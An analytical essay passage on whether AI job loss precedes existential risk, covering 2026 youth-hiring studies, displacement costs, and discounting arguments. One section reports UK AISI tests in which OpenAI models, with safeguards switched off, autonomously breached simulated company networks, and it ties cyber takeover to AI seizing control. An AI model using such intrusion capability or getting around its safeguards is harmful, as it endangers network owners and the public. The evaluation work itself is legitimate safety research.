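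A long plateau in AI progress is about the strongest scenario for the view that job loss comes first. AI would have to learn most office work within a few years and then fail for decades to learn the rest, including whatever part of AI research would restart progress. That could happen, perhaps because, as Ord suspects, models can't yet supply the rare creative ideas behind big advances. Society could also choose to prolong a plateau, for instance by keeping human judges and priests. Korinek and Suh find that enough jobs of this kind could keep wages growing even after full automation became technically possible.

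Cost might also cause a plateau. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that for decades employers would still save money by using people, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But such a plateau also delays job loss, since employers won't replace clerks with AI that is more expensive. The same AI may still be cheap enough for someone who needs it only a few times, such as a person planning an attack.

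So a plateau separates the two problems in time only if the AI on it is capable and cheap enough to replace workers on a huge scale, but not capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous. The second condition is harder to count on, because dangerous abilities could arrive before the rest of AGI.

### The order so far

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures some of those abilities by having models attack simulated company networks. No model completed the attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026. AISI then built harder tests, the hardest of which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. By December, two OpenAI models had broken through in every run they completed, without human help, though an older OpenAI model never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

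Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would pass the test. The institute had already revised its estimates once. It shortened its estimate of how long the length of cyber task AI could reliably complete took to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

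The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. A real attacker would also have to get into the network first and stay ahead of its security team, as the researchers note in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Breaking into a simulated company is also a long way from ending humanity. It bears on existential risk mainly because an AI that tried to take control of the world would probably have to take over defended computers. Chemistry and biology, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers, matter more for engineered pathogens. Still, the cyber results make it harder to believe the second premise, that existential risk comes only with AGI. A model that can't do most people's jobs can already do something security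 experts consider dangerous, and it went from failing to succeeding within months.

Mass unemployment hasn't arrived. The American rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026) reports a euro area rate of 6.6 percent in October, up from 6.3 percent, and a rate of 15.7 percent among people under 25.

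The American unemployment rate makes the job market look stronger than it is. The number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million over the year, but the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). The number of people in work therefore hardly changed. Economists suspect that retirements and tighter immigration shrank the labour force. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports, and 28 percent of unemployed Americans had been out of work for at least 27 weeks.

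Layoffs were low in 2026, and the AI boom was creating some manual work. American construction firms added 95,000 jobs by October and factories 101,000, partly because companies were building so many data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). The overall unemployment rate can hide real trouble among young people or in particular occupations, which researchers have begun to measure, but it would show tens of millions of people out of work.

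One reason for this order is that job loss depends on adoption. Before AI can put millions of people out of work, thousands of employers have to buy it, reorganise around it and decide they can do without their staff. An attacker, by contrast, needs only one capable model and a way around its safeguards. The median successful run by the newer OpenAI model in AISI's test took about 15 hours and cost $168.

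## How much harm does AI job loss do, and how much can be prevented?

Employers in the United States and France have cut back on hiring young people for jobs that AI can do, but nobody has yet found AI destroying jobs across a whole economy. If that starts to happen, the harm could be large, because a worker who loses a long-held job typically loses more than a year's pay over the following decades, and existing programmes replace only a small part of that loss.

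### What the 2026 studies found

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take over or speed up.

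Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent.

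The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, while those already in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

Critics quickly offered other explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). That explanation now looks weak, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates hardly changes the gap. Education is a bigger problem for the Stanford team's result. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves that to 9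 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates. Or AI may be hurting graduates in particular because it does graduate work, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published in October for the French central bank, matched official records of hiring and departures with a survey of how firms use AI. New permanent contracts for people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. That gap of 20.8 points shrinks to 3.8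 points for workers over 50. Hiring on all kinds of contract fell by 22.1 percent in the exposed occupations, so employers weren't just replacing permanent contracts with temporary ones.

ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the drop in hiring of young people at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. That doesn't mean 75,000 fewer jobs, because departures also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations. If employers used to hire 100 young people for every 100 who left, they would now hire about 72 for every 77 who left, a net loss of five. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that nearly 600 of the roughly 6,000 firms surveyed used AI intensively, and that their total employment did not differ significantly from that of the others.

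By contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job departures in Canada, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The agency used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026. Youth hiring fell more in the jobs that AI is least able to do.

| Study | Age group | What it counts | Most exposed jobs | Least exposed jobs |
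|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to June 2026 | 22–25 | People employed | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France, to March 2026 | 21–29 | New permanent contracts | Down 28% | Down 8% |
| Canada, to August 2026 | 15–29 | Monthly hiring rate | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

The findings conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. The American figure is the number of people employed, while the other two describe hiring, which can fall because fewer people leave their jobs. The Canadian age group includes teenagers. The ADP sample leaves out part-time workers and contains few very small firms, and the gap it shows is larger than in national surveys. Conditions also differ between countries. French law makes it hard to dismiss permanent staff, so employers there tend to adjust by not hiring. Canada has had American tariffs and abrupt changes in immigration, which could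 hide an effect of AI as easily as be mistaken for one.

Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Canadian study, also thinks that people mistake the end of the pandemic hiring boom for an effect of AI. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs rose above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021 and has since fallen to 1.9 percent. The end of the boom may also explain one of the most striking French figures, a 42 percent fall in permanent hires of young developers and software engineers since 2022.

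None of these studies shows that AI caused the changes. The French team measured how firms used AI only in early 2026, long after the hiring gaps had opened. The French Treasury paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that researchers can't yet determine the total effect on employment, because firms have adopted AI only modestly and too little time has passed. It adds that some employers blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons. The studies also don't track what happened to the young people employers didn't hire. Some may have found other work or just started their careers later.

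Still, AI is probably responsible for some of the fall in entry-level hiring. Researchers have found similar effects on young workers in other American and British data, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. An Irish government report also found that employers had adjusted mainly through hiring, as Gizmodo reports. And interest rates or the after-effects of the pandemic wouldn't obviously hit young people hardest in just the occupations where users hand whole tasks to AI.

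Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* describes a second French study, which found that bookkeepers, administrative staff and secretaries were the most exposed of the large occupations. Women hold 63 percent of the most exposed jobs. Office staff in administration and management are more exposed than managers and earn less, averaging €13.10 an hour after deductions against €29.70. However, exposure scores describe what AI could do, and an exposed occupation can gain jobs if lower costs bring in more customers.

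### What losing a job costs a person

Economists have studied displaced workers for decades, mostly by comparing people who lost jobs in mass layoffs with similar people who kept theirs. They study mass layoffs because an employer that dismisses much of its staff is less likely to be selecting the worst workers.

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan's 1993 paper *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* followed people in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with a struggling employer before leaving it in the 1980s. Years later they were still earning about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. Most found work again, but the skills they had used in their old jobs were worth less to their new employers, and they lost the pay that came with seniority.

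The loss depends heavily on the state of the labour market. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter added up twenty years of lost earnings for American men who had held their jobs for at least three years, giving later years less weight. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' pay if they lost their jobs when unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8 percent.

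Job loss can also shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter's *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) linked records of long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania to death records. In the year after displacement, the men's death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. Twenty years later, it was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If it stayed that high for the rest of their lives, men displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Danish research on plant closures, where everyone loses their job regardless of health, also found higher mortality.

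Job loss also harms workers' families. Philip Oreopoulos, Marianne Page and Ann Huff Stevens found in 2008 that Canadian men whose fathers had lost their jobs in firm closures earned about 9 percent less as adults than similar men whose fathers had not.

Most of these findings come from long-serving men, many of them in declining industries, and people who have spent less time in a job usually lose less. The findings also don't cover the young people in the 2026 studies, who were never hired. A better comparison for them is graduates who enter the labour market in a recession. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian graduates who did so initially earned about 9 percent less, but the loss halved within five years and faded away within ten. Young people might recover more slowly from AI, because entry-level jobs come back after a recession and those lost to AI may not.

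### The bill for a million workers

The lost earnings from a wave of displacement are roughly:

number of workers × yearly pay × years of pay lost

Suppose AI displaces one million American workers who have been in their jobs for at least three years and earn $60,000 a year. If unemployment is low, each loses 1.4 years' pay, or $84,000, for a total of $84 billion. If unemployment is high, the losses double to $168,000 each and $168 billion in total. A million is plausible, since employers displaced 2.6 million workers with that much tenure from 2021 through 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and AI would add to that.

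Early deaths could do more harm than lost pay. Governments price small reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, about $10 million in the United States. A 40-year-old can expect to live about 40 more years, so that comes to about $250,000 per year of life. If a million displaced workers each lost 1 to 1.5 years of life, as the Pennsylvania men may have, the loss would be worth another $250 billion to $375 billion, bringing the total to about $330 billion to $540 billion.

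That is close to a worst case, because the death rates come from one state during an industrial collapse and many of the lost years fall in old age. Lost pay may also cause some of the harm to health, so cash might prevent part of it. A sensible estimate of the harm to a million displaced workers ranges from about $84 billion, if few of them die early, to several hundred billion.

These figures measure harm to the displaced workers. Society as a whole may lose much less or even gain. When software does a bookkeeper's work for less money, the firm's owners and customers keep the difference, and in principle they could compensate the bookkeeper and still come out ahead. The $84 billion is about a quarter of one percent of American national income, so the country could afford to replace it, though whether it would depends on politics.

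### Slow automation does less harm

Slow automation gives people time to retire, retrain and move. Suppose an occupation employs a million people, 4 percent of whom retire or leave for other work each year. If the number of jobs shrinks by 3.4 percent a year, half the jobs will be gone in twenty years without layoffs. If half the jobs disappear in three years, at most about 115,000 people will have left on their own, and employers will have to lay off at least 385,000. If each of those workers loses 2.8 years' pay, together they will lose about $65 billion.

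Speed also affects what happens to people after they are laid off. When most offices in a city cut staff at once, displaced workers crowd into the jobs that remain, as in Korinek and Suh's model, and local shops lose customers. The surge of Chinese imports after 2001 had this effect on many American manufacturing towns. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that employment in the hardest-hit areas had still not recovered in 2019, even though the surge had levelled off by about 2010.

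Telephone operators are a milder example. Between the 1920s and the 1970s, American cities switched one after another from human operators to mechanical exchanges, and each switch was sudden for the operators there. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the switches made before 1940, when operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young women. Young women in later cohorts were just as likely to have jobs, because secretarial and service work grew. But women who were already operators when their city switched were more likely to end up in lower-paid jobs or out of work.

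A long timeline may reduce the harm from job loss as well as the existential risk. If AGI is forty years away because AI is improving slowly, most of today's workers will have retired before it arrives, and young people can avoid occupations that are visibly shrinking. Anyone who argues that a long wait makes a catastrophe less urgent should accept that it may also make job loss less urgent.

A distant AGI doesn't guarantee slow automation, though, since AI could take over much office work quickly and then reach a plateau. The harm to workers depends on how quickly employers adopt the AI that already exists. The 2026 studies suggest that employers have so far been shrinking exposed jobs mostly by hiring fewer people, as in the slow version of the example. That spares existing staff but leaves fewer openings for young people.

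### What money can do

Unemployment benefits do the most immediate good. Jonathan Gruber estimated in 1997 that Americans who lost their jobs cut their spending on food by about 7 percent, and would have cut it by 22 percent without benefits. But benefits also lead some people to take longer to find work, and they end long before the losses do. American states typically replace about half of a worker's previous pay, up to a cap, for at most 26 weeks. The worker on $60,000 would receive no more than $15,000, or 18 percent of the $84,000 she stands to lose.

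Wage insurance targets the rest of the loss by topping up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job. A US federal scheme for workers displaced by foreign trade paid those over 50 half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, usually capped at $10,000. In a 2024 paper, Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the scheme paid for itself through extra tax revenue and lower benefit payments. But wage insurance helps only if there are jobs to go back to. The larger programme that included the scheme stopped accepting newly displaced workers in 2022.

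The evidence on retraining is mixed. In 2017, the research firm Mathematica completed a large randomised evaluation of federal programmes, which found that offering people money for training did not raise their earnings over the next 30 months. Hyman found that workers displaced by trade earned about $50,000 more over ten years if they received training and support, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. Programmes that screen applicants and train them for specific industries, often with employers' help, have raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent in randomised trials. Some of these gains may come from choosing people likely to succeed.

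The most relevant study for AI is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Benjamin Lahey, Karen Ni and Laura Pilossoph, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in 2025. They used records of more than 1.6 million spells of federally funded job training from 2012 to 2023, and compared people who trained with similar people who received only help finding work. Workers from AI-exposed occupations gained from training, though about 25 percent less than other workers. Those who trained for jobs that use a lot of AI gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. Hyman and colleagues estimate that workers in 25 to 40 percent of occupations can raise their pay by moving into more AI-intensive work.

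That evidence supports some retraining, but it is a weak guide to how well retraining would work during mass displacement. The gains came almost entirely from the most recent years, when employers were desperate for staff. If AI were displacing millions of people at once, courses would have to prepare them for jobs that might not exist, or that AI might learn to do before they graduated. Where training wasn't randomly assigned, the trainees may also have been more motivated than the people they were compared with.

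An advantage of giving people cash is that nobody has to predict which jobs will survive. In an American experiment, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave a thousand people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group $50 a month. The first group worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, a small effect given the size of the payments. They were less stressed and more food secure at first, but these improvements faded. We can't tell from the experiment what would happen if everyone received such payments, or if most recipients had no chance of finding work.

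Paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost the United States about $4 trillion a year. If wages are shrinking, a government can't raise that from taxes on wages. Suppose workers earn 60 out of a national income of 100, and the government collects 18 by taxing wages at 30 percent. If AI cuts the workers' share to 20, the same tax collects only 6. A tax of 22.5 percent on the 80 that now goes to owners of capital would by itself bring in 18.

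Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, make a general version of this argument. Like Restrepo, they expect full automation to leave workers with a vanishing share of income and the owners of computers and robots with nearly all of it. Ownership is very concentrated. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, the American figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shareholdings. They therefore favour either a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and grows with capital income, or "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in the machines.

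Neither policy has a track record at that scale, and both are harder for countries that don't own much AI. If the profits go abroad, a French or Kenyan government may have little to tax. Growiec and colleagues point out that, for people in those countries, losing the income to foreign owners has the same effect on inequality as losing it to an AI that controls its own wealth. Their proposals also depend on AI doing what people want.

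Governments could also try to influence what firms use AI for. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, found that firms using AI for research and innovation tended to add staff, while those using it to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more people. This doesn't show that subsidising innovation would protect jobs, since firms that were already growing may choose to use AI differently.

### Is there anything useful left to fund?

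Displaced workers already get a lot of public money, though less than they need. In 2016, White House economists estimated that the US spent about 0.1 percent of national income on programmes that help people change jobs, much less than most rich countries. The same share today would be about $30 billion a year. Unemployment benefits cost another $30 billion to $40 billion in a year without a recession. The government can spend far more in an emergency. Regular and pandemic unemployment benefits cost nearly $900 billion from 2020 to 2023.

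An extra $10 million of charitable money would increase the normal annual total by less than 0.02 percent. It would pay for 2,000 people to take ordinary training courses at $5,000 each. That would be worthwhile if the courses worked, but job training as such is not neglected, and the case for a donor to put it ahead of everything else is weak.

People who work on job loss have a good argument for planning for very large displacement before it happens. Existing programmes are designed for a labour market in which most people who lose their jobs find others within months. American unemployment benefits depend on payroll taxes, which would shrink just as claims rose. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes together supply more than four fifths of federal revenue, much of it from wages. A government that waited for mass unemployment before redesigning its taxes would have to do so while its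 revenue was falling.

Poor preparation made unemployment aid slower and less precise during the pandemic. In March 2020, Congress wanted to replace the wages of people who lost their jobs, but many states' computer systems were too old to calculate a different supplement for each worker, so everyone got the same extra $600 a week. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that 76 percent of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work. Many people also waited weeks for their first payment. Better software would have cost little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars in benefits that the old systems handled.

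The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which governments that act too soon may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. For job loss, governments can partly avoid this dilemma by tying a policy to a measurable event. For example, a law could extend benefits automatically when unemployment passes 8 percent, and would cost almost nothing if that never happened. The unemployment rate doesn't count young people who give up looking for work, so the law would also need to take hiring data into account.

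Small sums could also matter in research. Brookings, an American think tank, describes research on AI and the labour market as being at an early stage, and cites new efforts to identify which workers could adapt if AI took their jobs. A donor who wants to help displaced workers would probably achieve more by testing policies that governments might later adopt than by paying for courses. A few million dollars could fund a trial of wage insurance among office workers under 50, whom the American scheme never covered.

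## Is a catastrophe worth less to prevent if it lies further off?

Preventing a catastrophe is worth less if it lies further off, but mainly to people alive today, because fewer of them would still be around to benefit. For anyone who also cares about later generations, a delay of a few decades makes little difference. So the fourth premise, that the later problem can wait, depends partly on whose lives count. (It also depends on whether researchers can put the work off, which is a separate question.)

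### Reasons to count a later harm for less

Economists discount future costs and benefits, which means counting them for less the later they come. US agencies use rates between 2 and 7 percent a year, as Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Over long periods the choice of rate matters enormously. This is how much a future death counts for, compared with a death today:

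| Discount rate | In 10 years | In 40 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 67% | 37% |
| 3% | 74% | 31% | 5% |
| 7% | 51% | 7% | 0.1% |

One reason to discount future benefits is that people expect to be richer later, and an extra $1,000 means less to someone who already has plenty. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) accept this reason for discounting money, but not joy or suffering. A person's death is no less bad because they are richer, and growth may even be a reason to give later deaths more weight, since people pay more to stay alive as they get richer.

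It also makes sense to discount a benefit if there may be nobody left to receive it. For extinction, the size of this discount depends on whose lives count. Most of today's 60-year-olds will have died of something else forty years from now, so preventing a catastrophe then does little for them. Humanity as a whole is much more likely to last that long. Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes at one in six by 2100, a figure quoted in Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. That is about 0.2 percent a year, which would reduce the value of preventing an extinction forty years away by less than a tenth.

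Pure time preference means caring less about something just because it happens later. Greaves and colleagues reject it with an example. Suppose you can save one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years, and nothing else depends on the choice. They think you clearly should save the two, but anyone whose pure time preference is above about 0.8 percent a year has to save the one. That seems hard to defend as a view about what matters, though plenty of people feel less concern for the distant future, and a democratic government can't simply ignore how its voters feel.

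### How much should people pay to avoid a 1 percent risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) leaves later generations out of his main calculation. He starts from the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, the usual American figure, then avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

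In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a risk that arrives once, at the end of a period of some years. Every dollar they spend on safety is a dollar they can't enjoy now, but it makes them a little more likely to enjoy the rest of their lives. They should go on spending until the last dollar brings as much benefit as it costs, which gives

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

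Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of consumption for an average American. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, multiplying both by 180 gives 1.8 percent, so people should spend a little under 2 percent of their income on reducing the risk.

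The full version lets effectiveness change as spending rises. Jones assumes that half of the 1 percent risk is unavoidable, and that each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves whatever remains of the other half:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × ½^(years of GDP spent)

He also assumes that the catastrophe would come in ten years, discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and treats everyone as a 40-year-old with 40 years to live. When the danger arrives, each person has 30 years left, worth $7.5 million. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

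If the catastrophe is five years away, the best amount to spend on preventing it is 16.9 percent of GDP a year. If it's twenty years away, the best amount falls to 10.2 percent a year, but people pay it for longer, so the total rises from 0.8 to 2.0 years of GDP. On these figures, a more distant catastrophe calls for more spending overall.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He let the risk vary from 0 to 2 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the date from 5 to 20 years away, and varied how much of the risk money could remove and how easily. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in 33.1 percent of the runs it was zero. Spending nothing is best when, roughly,

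share of avoidable risk that a year's GDP removes × number of years × value of removing all the avoidable risk < 1

where the value is in years of GDP. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would be 0.3, and people should spend nothing. The runs with zero spending mostly combine a low risk with money that buys little safety. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10 percent, only 12.8 percent of the runs came out at zero.

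### A problem with the cost

The spending shares in Jones's March 2025 working paper look too high by his own standards. Giving up 15.8 percent of consumption for ten years costs the average American about $88,000. This lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when he calculates the cost. If the cost also covers ten years, the number of years drops out of the product above, leaving 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. Jones still says in the abstract of his published chapter that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios.

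A larger risk can still justify spending. The table compares Jones's results with those the same formulas produce when the cost covers the whole period and the risk is 5 percent, the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers.

| Years until the catastrophe | Jones, 1% risk: GDP per year | Total, in years of GDP | Full cost, 5% risk: GDP per year | Total, in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
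| 5 | 16.9% | 0.8 | 16.9% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 15.8% | 1.6 | 8.3% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 10.2% | 2.0 | 1.5% | 0.3 |

With the full cost included, the timing of the catastrophe matters much more. Total spending no longer rises when the catastrophe is further away, and it is less than half as much for a catastrophe twenty years away as for one ten years away.

If the catastrophe is far enough away, the best amount to spend on preventing it falls to zero. Jones doesn't calculate when this happens, but his formulas as they stand put it at about 37 years, because his 40-year-old then has almost nothing left to lose. With the full cost and a 5 percent risk, it happens at about 24 years. Someone who cares only about people now alive, and expects AGI in forty years, could take this as support for the fourth premise.

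But the cut-off is sharp only because everyone in the model is the same age, whereas a child born this year could easily be alive in eighty years. The cut-off also moves later if future people count. Jones tries adding one more generation as large as today's, with each life worth twice the remaining life of his 40-year-old. If that means $20 million a life, the cut-off in the full-cost version moves from about 24 years to about 180, and only the 1 percent discount rate stops it from moving further. In Jones's own version, spending is still worthwhile when the catastrophe is forty years away if people value all later generations together at just 6 percent or so of those now alive.

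It's also unclear what the money would buy. The economist Danial Lashkari notes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If safety requires building AI more slowly, people would have to wait longer for new medicine and economic growth, and Jones leaves that out. Lashkari also asks whether human extinction would be a greater loss than the sum of everyone's deaths. If it would, Jones undervalues preventing it.

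### When later generations count

Greaves and colleagues think later generations should count most in the decision. They defend strong longtermism, the view that in many situations the most important feature of what we do is its effect on the long-run future. Suppose humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of surviving for another billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then 100 trillion, more than 10,000 times the number alive today.

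With that many future lives at stake, the date of a catastrophe hardly matters. An extra forty years would add about four billion lives, or 0.004 percent of the total, so preventing extinction in 2066 would save nearly as many future lives as preventing it in 2026.

The same arithmetic makes prevention look very cheap. If £1 billion could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. Greaves and colleagues compare this with the roughly four lives that £10,000 would save if given to the best global health charities. But the 0.001 points is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much £1 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk. The reduction could be much smaller, or the spending could even raise the risk.

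Many people also deny that failing to create future people is a loss to anyone. On person-affecting views, we have reason to make people's lives go well, but not to bring more people into existence. Extinction would still be terrible for those it killed, but the absence of future people wouldn't make it worse. Greaves and colleagues reply that AI should worry people with these views too, because advanced AI systems might run human affairs for a very long time, and giving them the right values would improve lives that will exist anyway. This is a good reply if humanity survives under bad AI, but it doesn't show that extinction is worse than the deaths involved.

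Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't use the longtermist argument, because it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters wouldn't accept. They argue from ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade. They propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion, which they think would lower the chance of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least five billion people) by at least 0.1 percentage points.

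That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then take the worst case for timing, in which all the costs come now and the whole benefit comes in ten years, and discount at 7 percent. The benefit is still $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

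By Shulman and Thornley's numbers, the same reduction in risk would still be worth $400 billion if the catastrophe were up to about 17 years away at a discount rate of 7 percent, or up to about 39 years away at 3 percent. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, the Department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, and a 3 percent rate, the limit is more than a century.

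In Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion, or about 1.4 percent of a year's American GDP, would lower the risk by only about 0.005 points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. Neither figure rests on much evidence. Shulman and Thornley would spend most of the money on preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. Their argument makes a good case for spending to prevent catastrophes in general, but a government could accept it and still doubt that the AI spending would work.

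### What people alive today stand to gain

If AGI goes well, a later arrival also delays its benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could lead to medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years.

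This makes avoiding a failure far more valuable. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.4 years of life to someone with 40 years left, but 14 years to someone who could have 1,400. The value of avoiding a failure also falls more gradually with its date than in Jones's model. If people die at a steady rate that leaves them 40 years on average, 78 percent of those alive now will still be alive in ten years, 61 percent in twenty and 37 percent in forty. For today's population as a group, making an AGI launch forty years from now safer is therefore worth 37 percent as much as making one safer today. With a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, that drops to about 11 percent.

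Bostrom uses the same numbers to argue against long delays. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise people's life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent. When waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay in his models is often a few months or years, and sometimes much longer. Discounting the future at 3 percent usually lengthens the best delay when AGI would extend life without improving the quality of life.

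The 97 percent figure is much less persuasive than it sounds because it depends on near-certain rejuvenation after a successful launch and treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between dying and doubling their remaining years. He also leaves out future generations and says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy. Still, the analysis gives people who care only about the living a reason to fund safety work even if AGI is decades off, since they might lose centuries of life rather than just the last few years of old age.

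### Can the risk be too high to bother?

Thorstad's 2022 paper accepts that future people count but challenges the claim that preventing an existential catastrophe has astronomical value. Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries like this one on average, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 percent. People who think extinction is very likely must therefore also expect a short future, unless the risk later falls.

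Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20 percent a century, the cut is two percentage points, and surviving this century secures about five centuries of value, including this one. If the risk is 2 percent, the cut is only 0.2 points, but surviving secures about fifty centuries. The gain in both cases is a tenth of a century. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth less when the risk is higher.

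The result changes if humanity is passing through a short "time of perils". If the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.01 percent a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is again worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, greater wealth or settling other planets would reduce the risk that much so soon.

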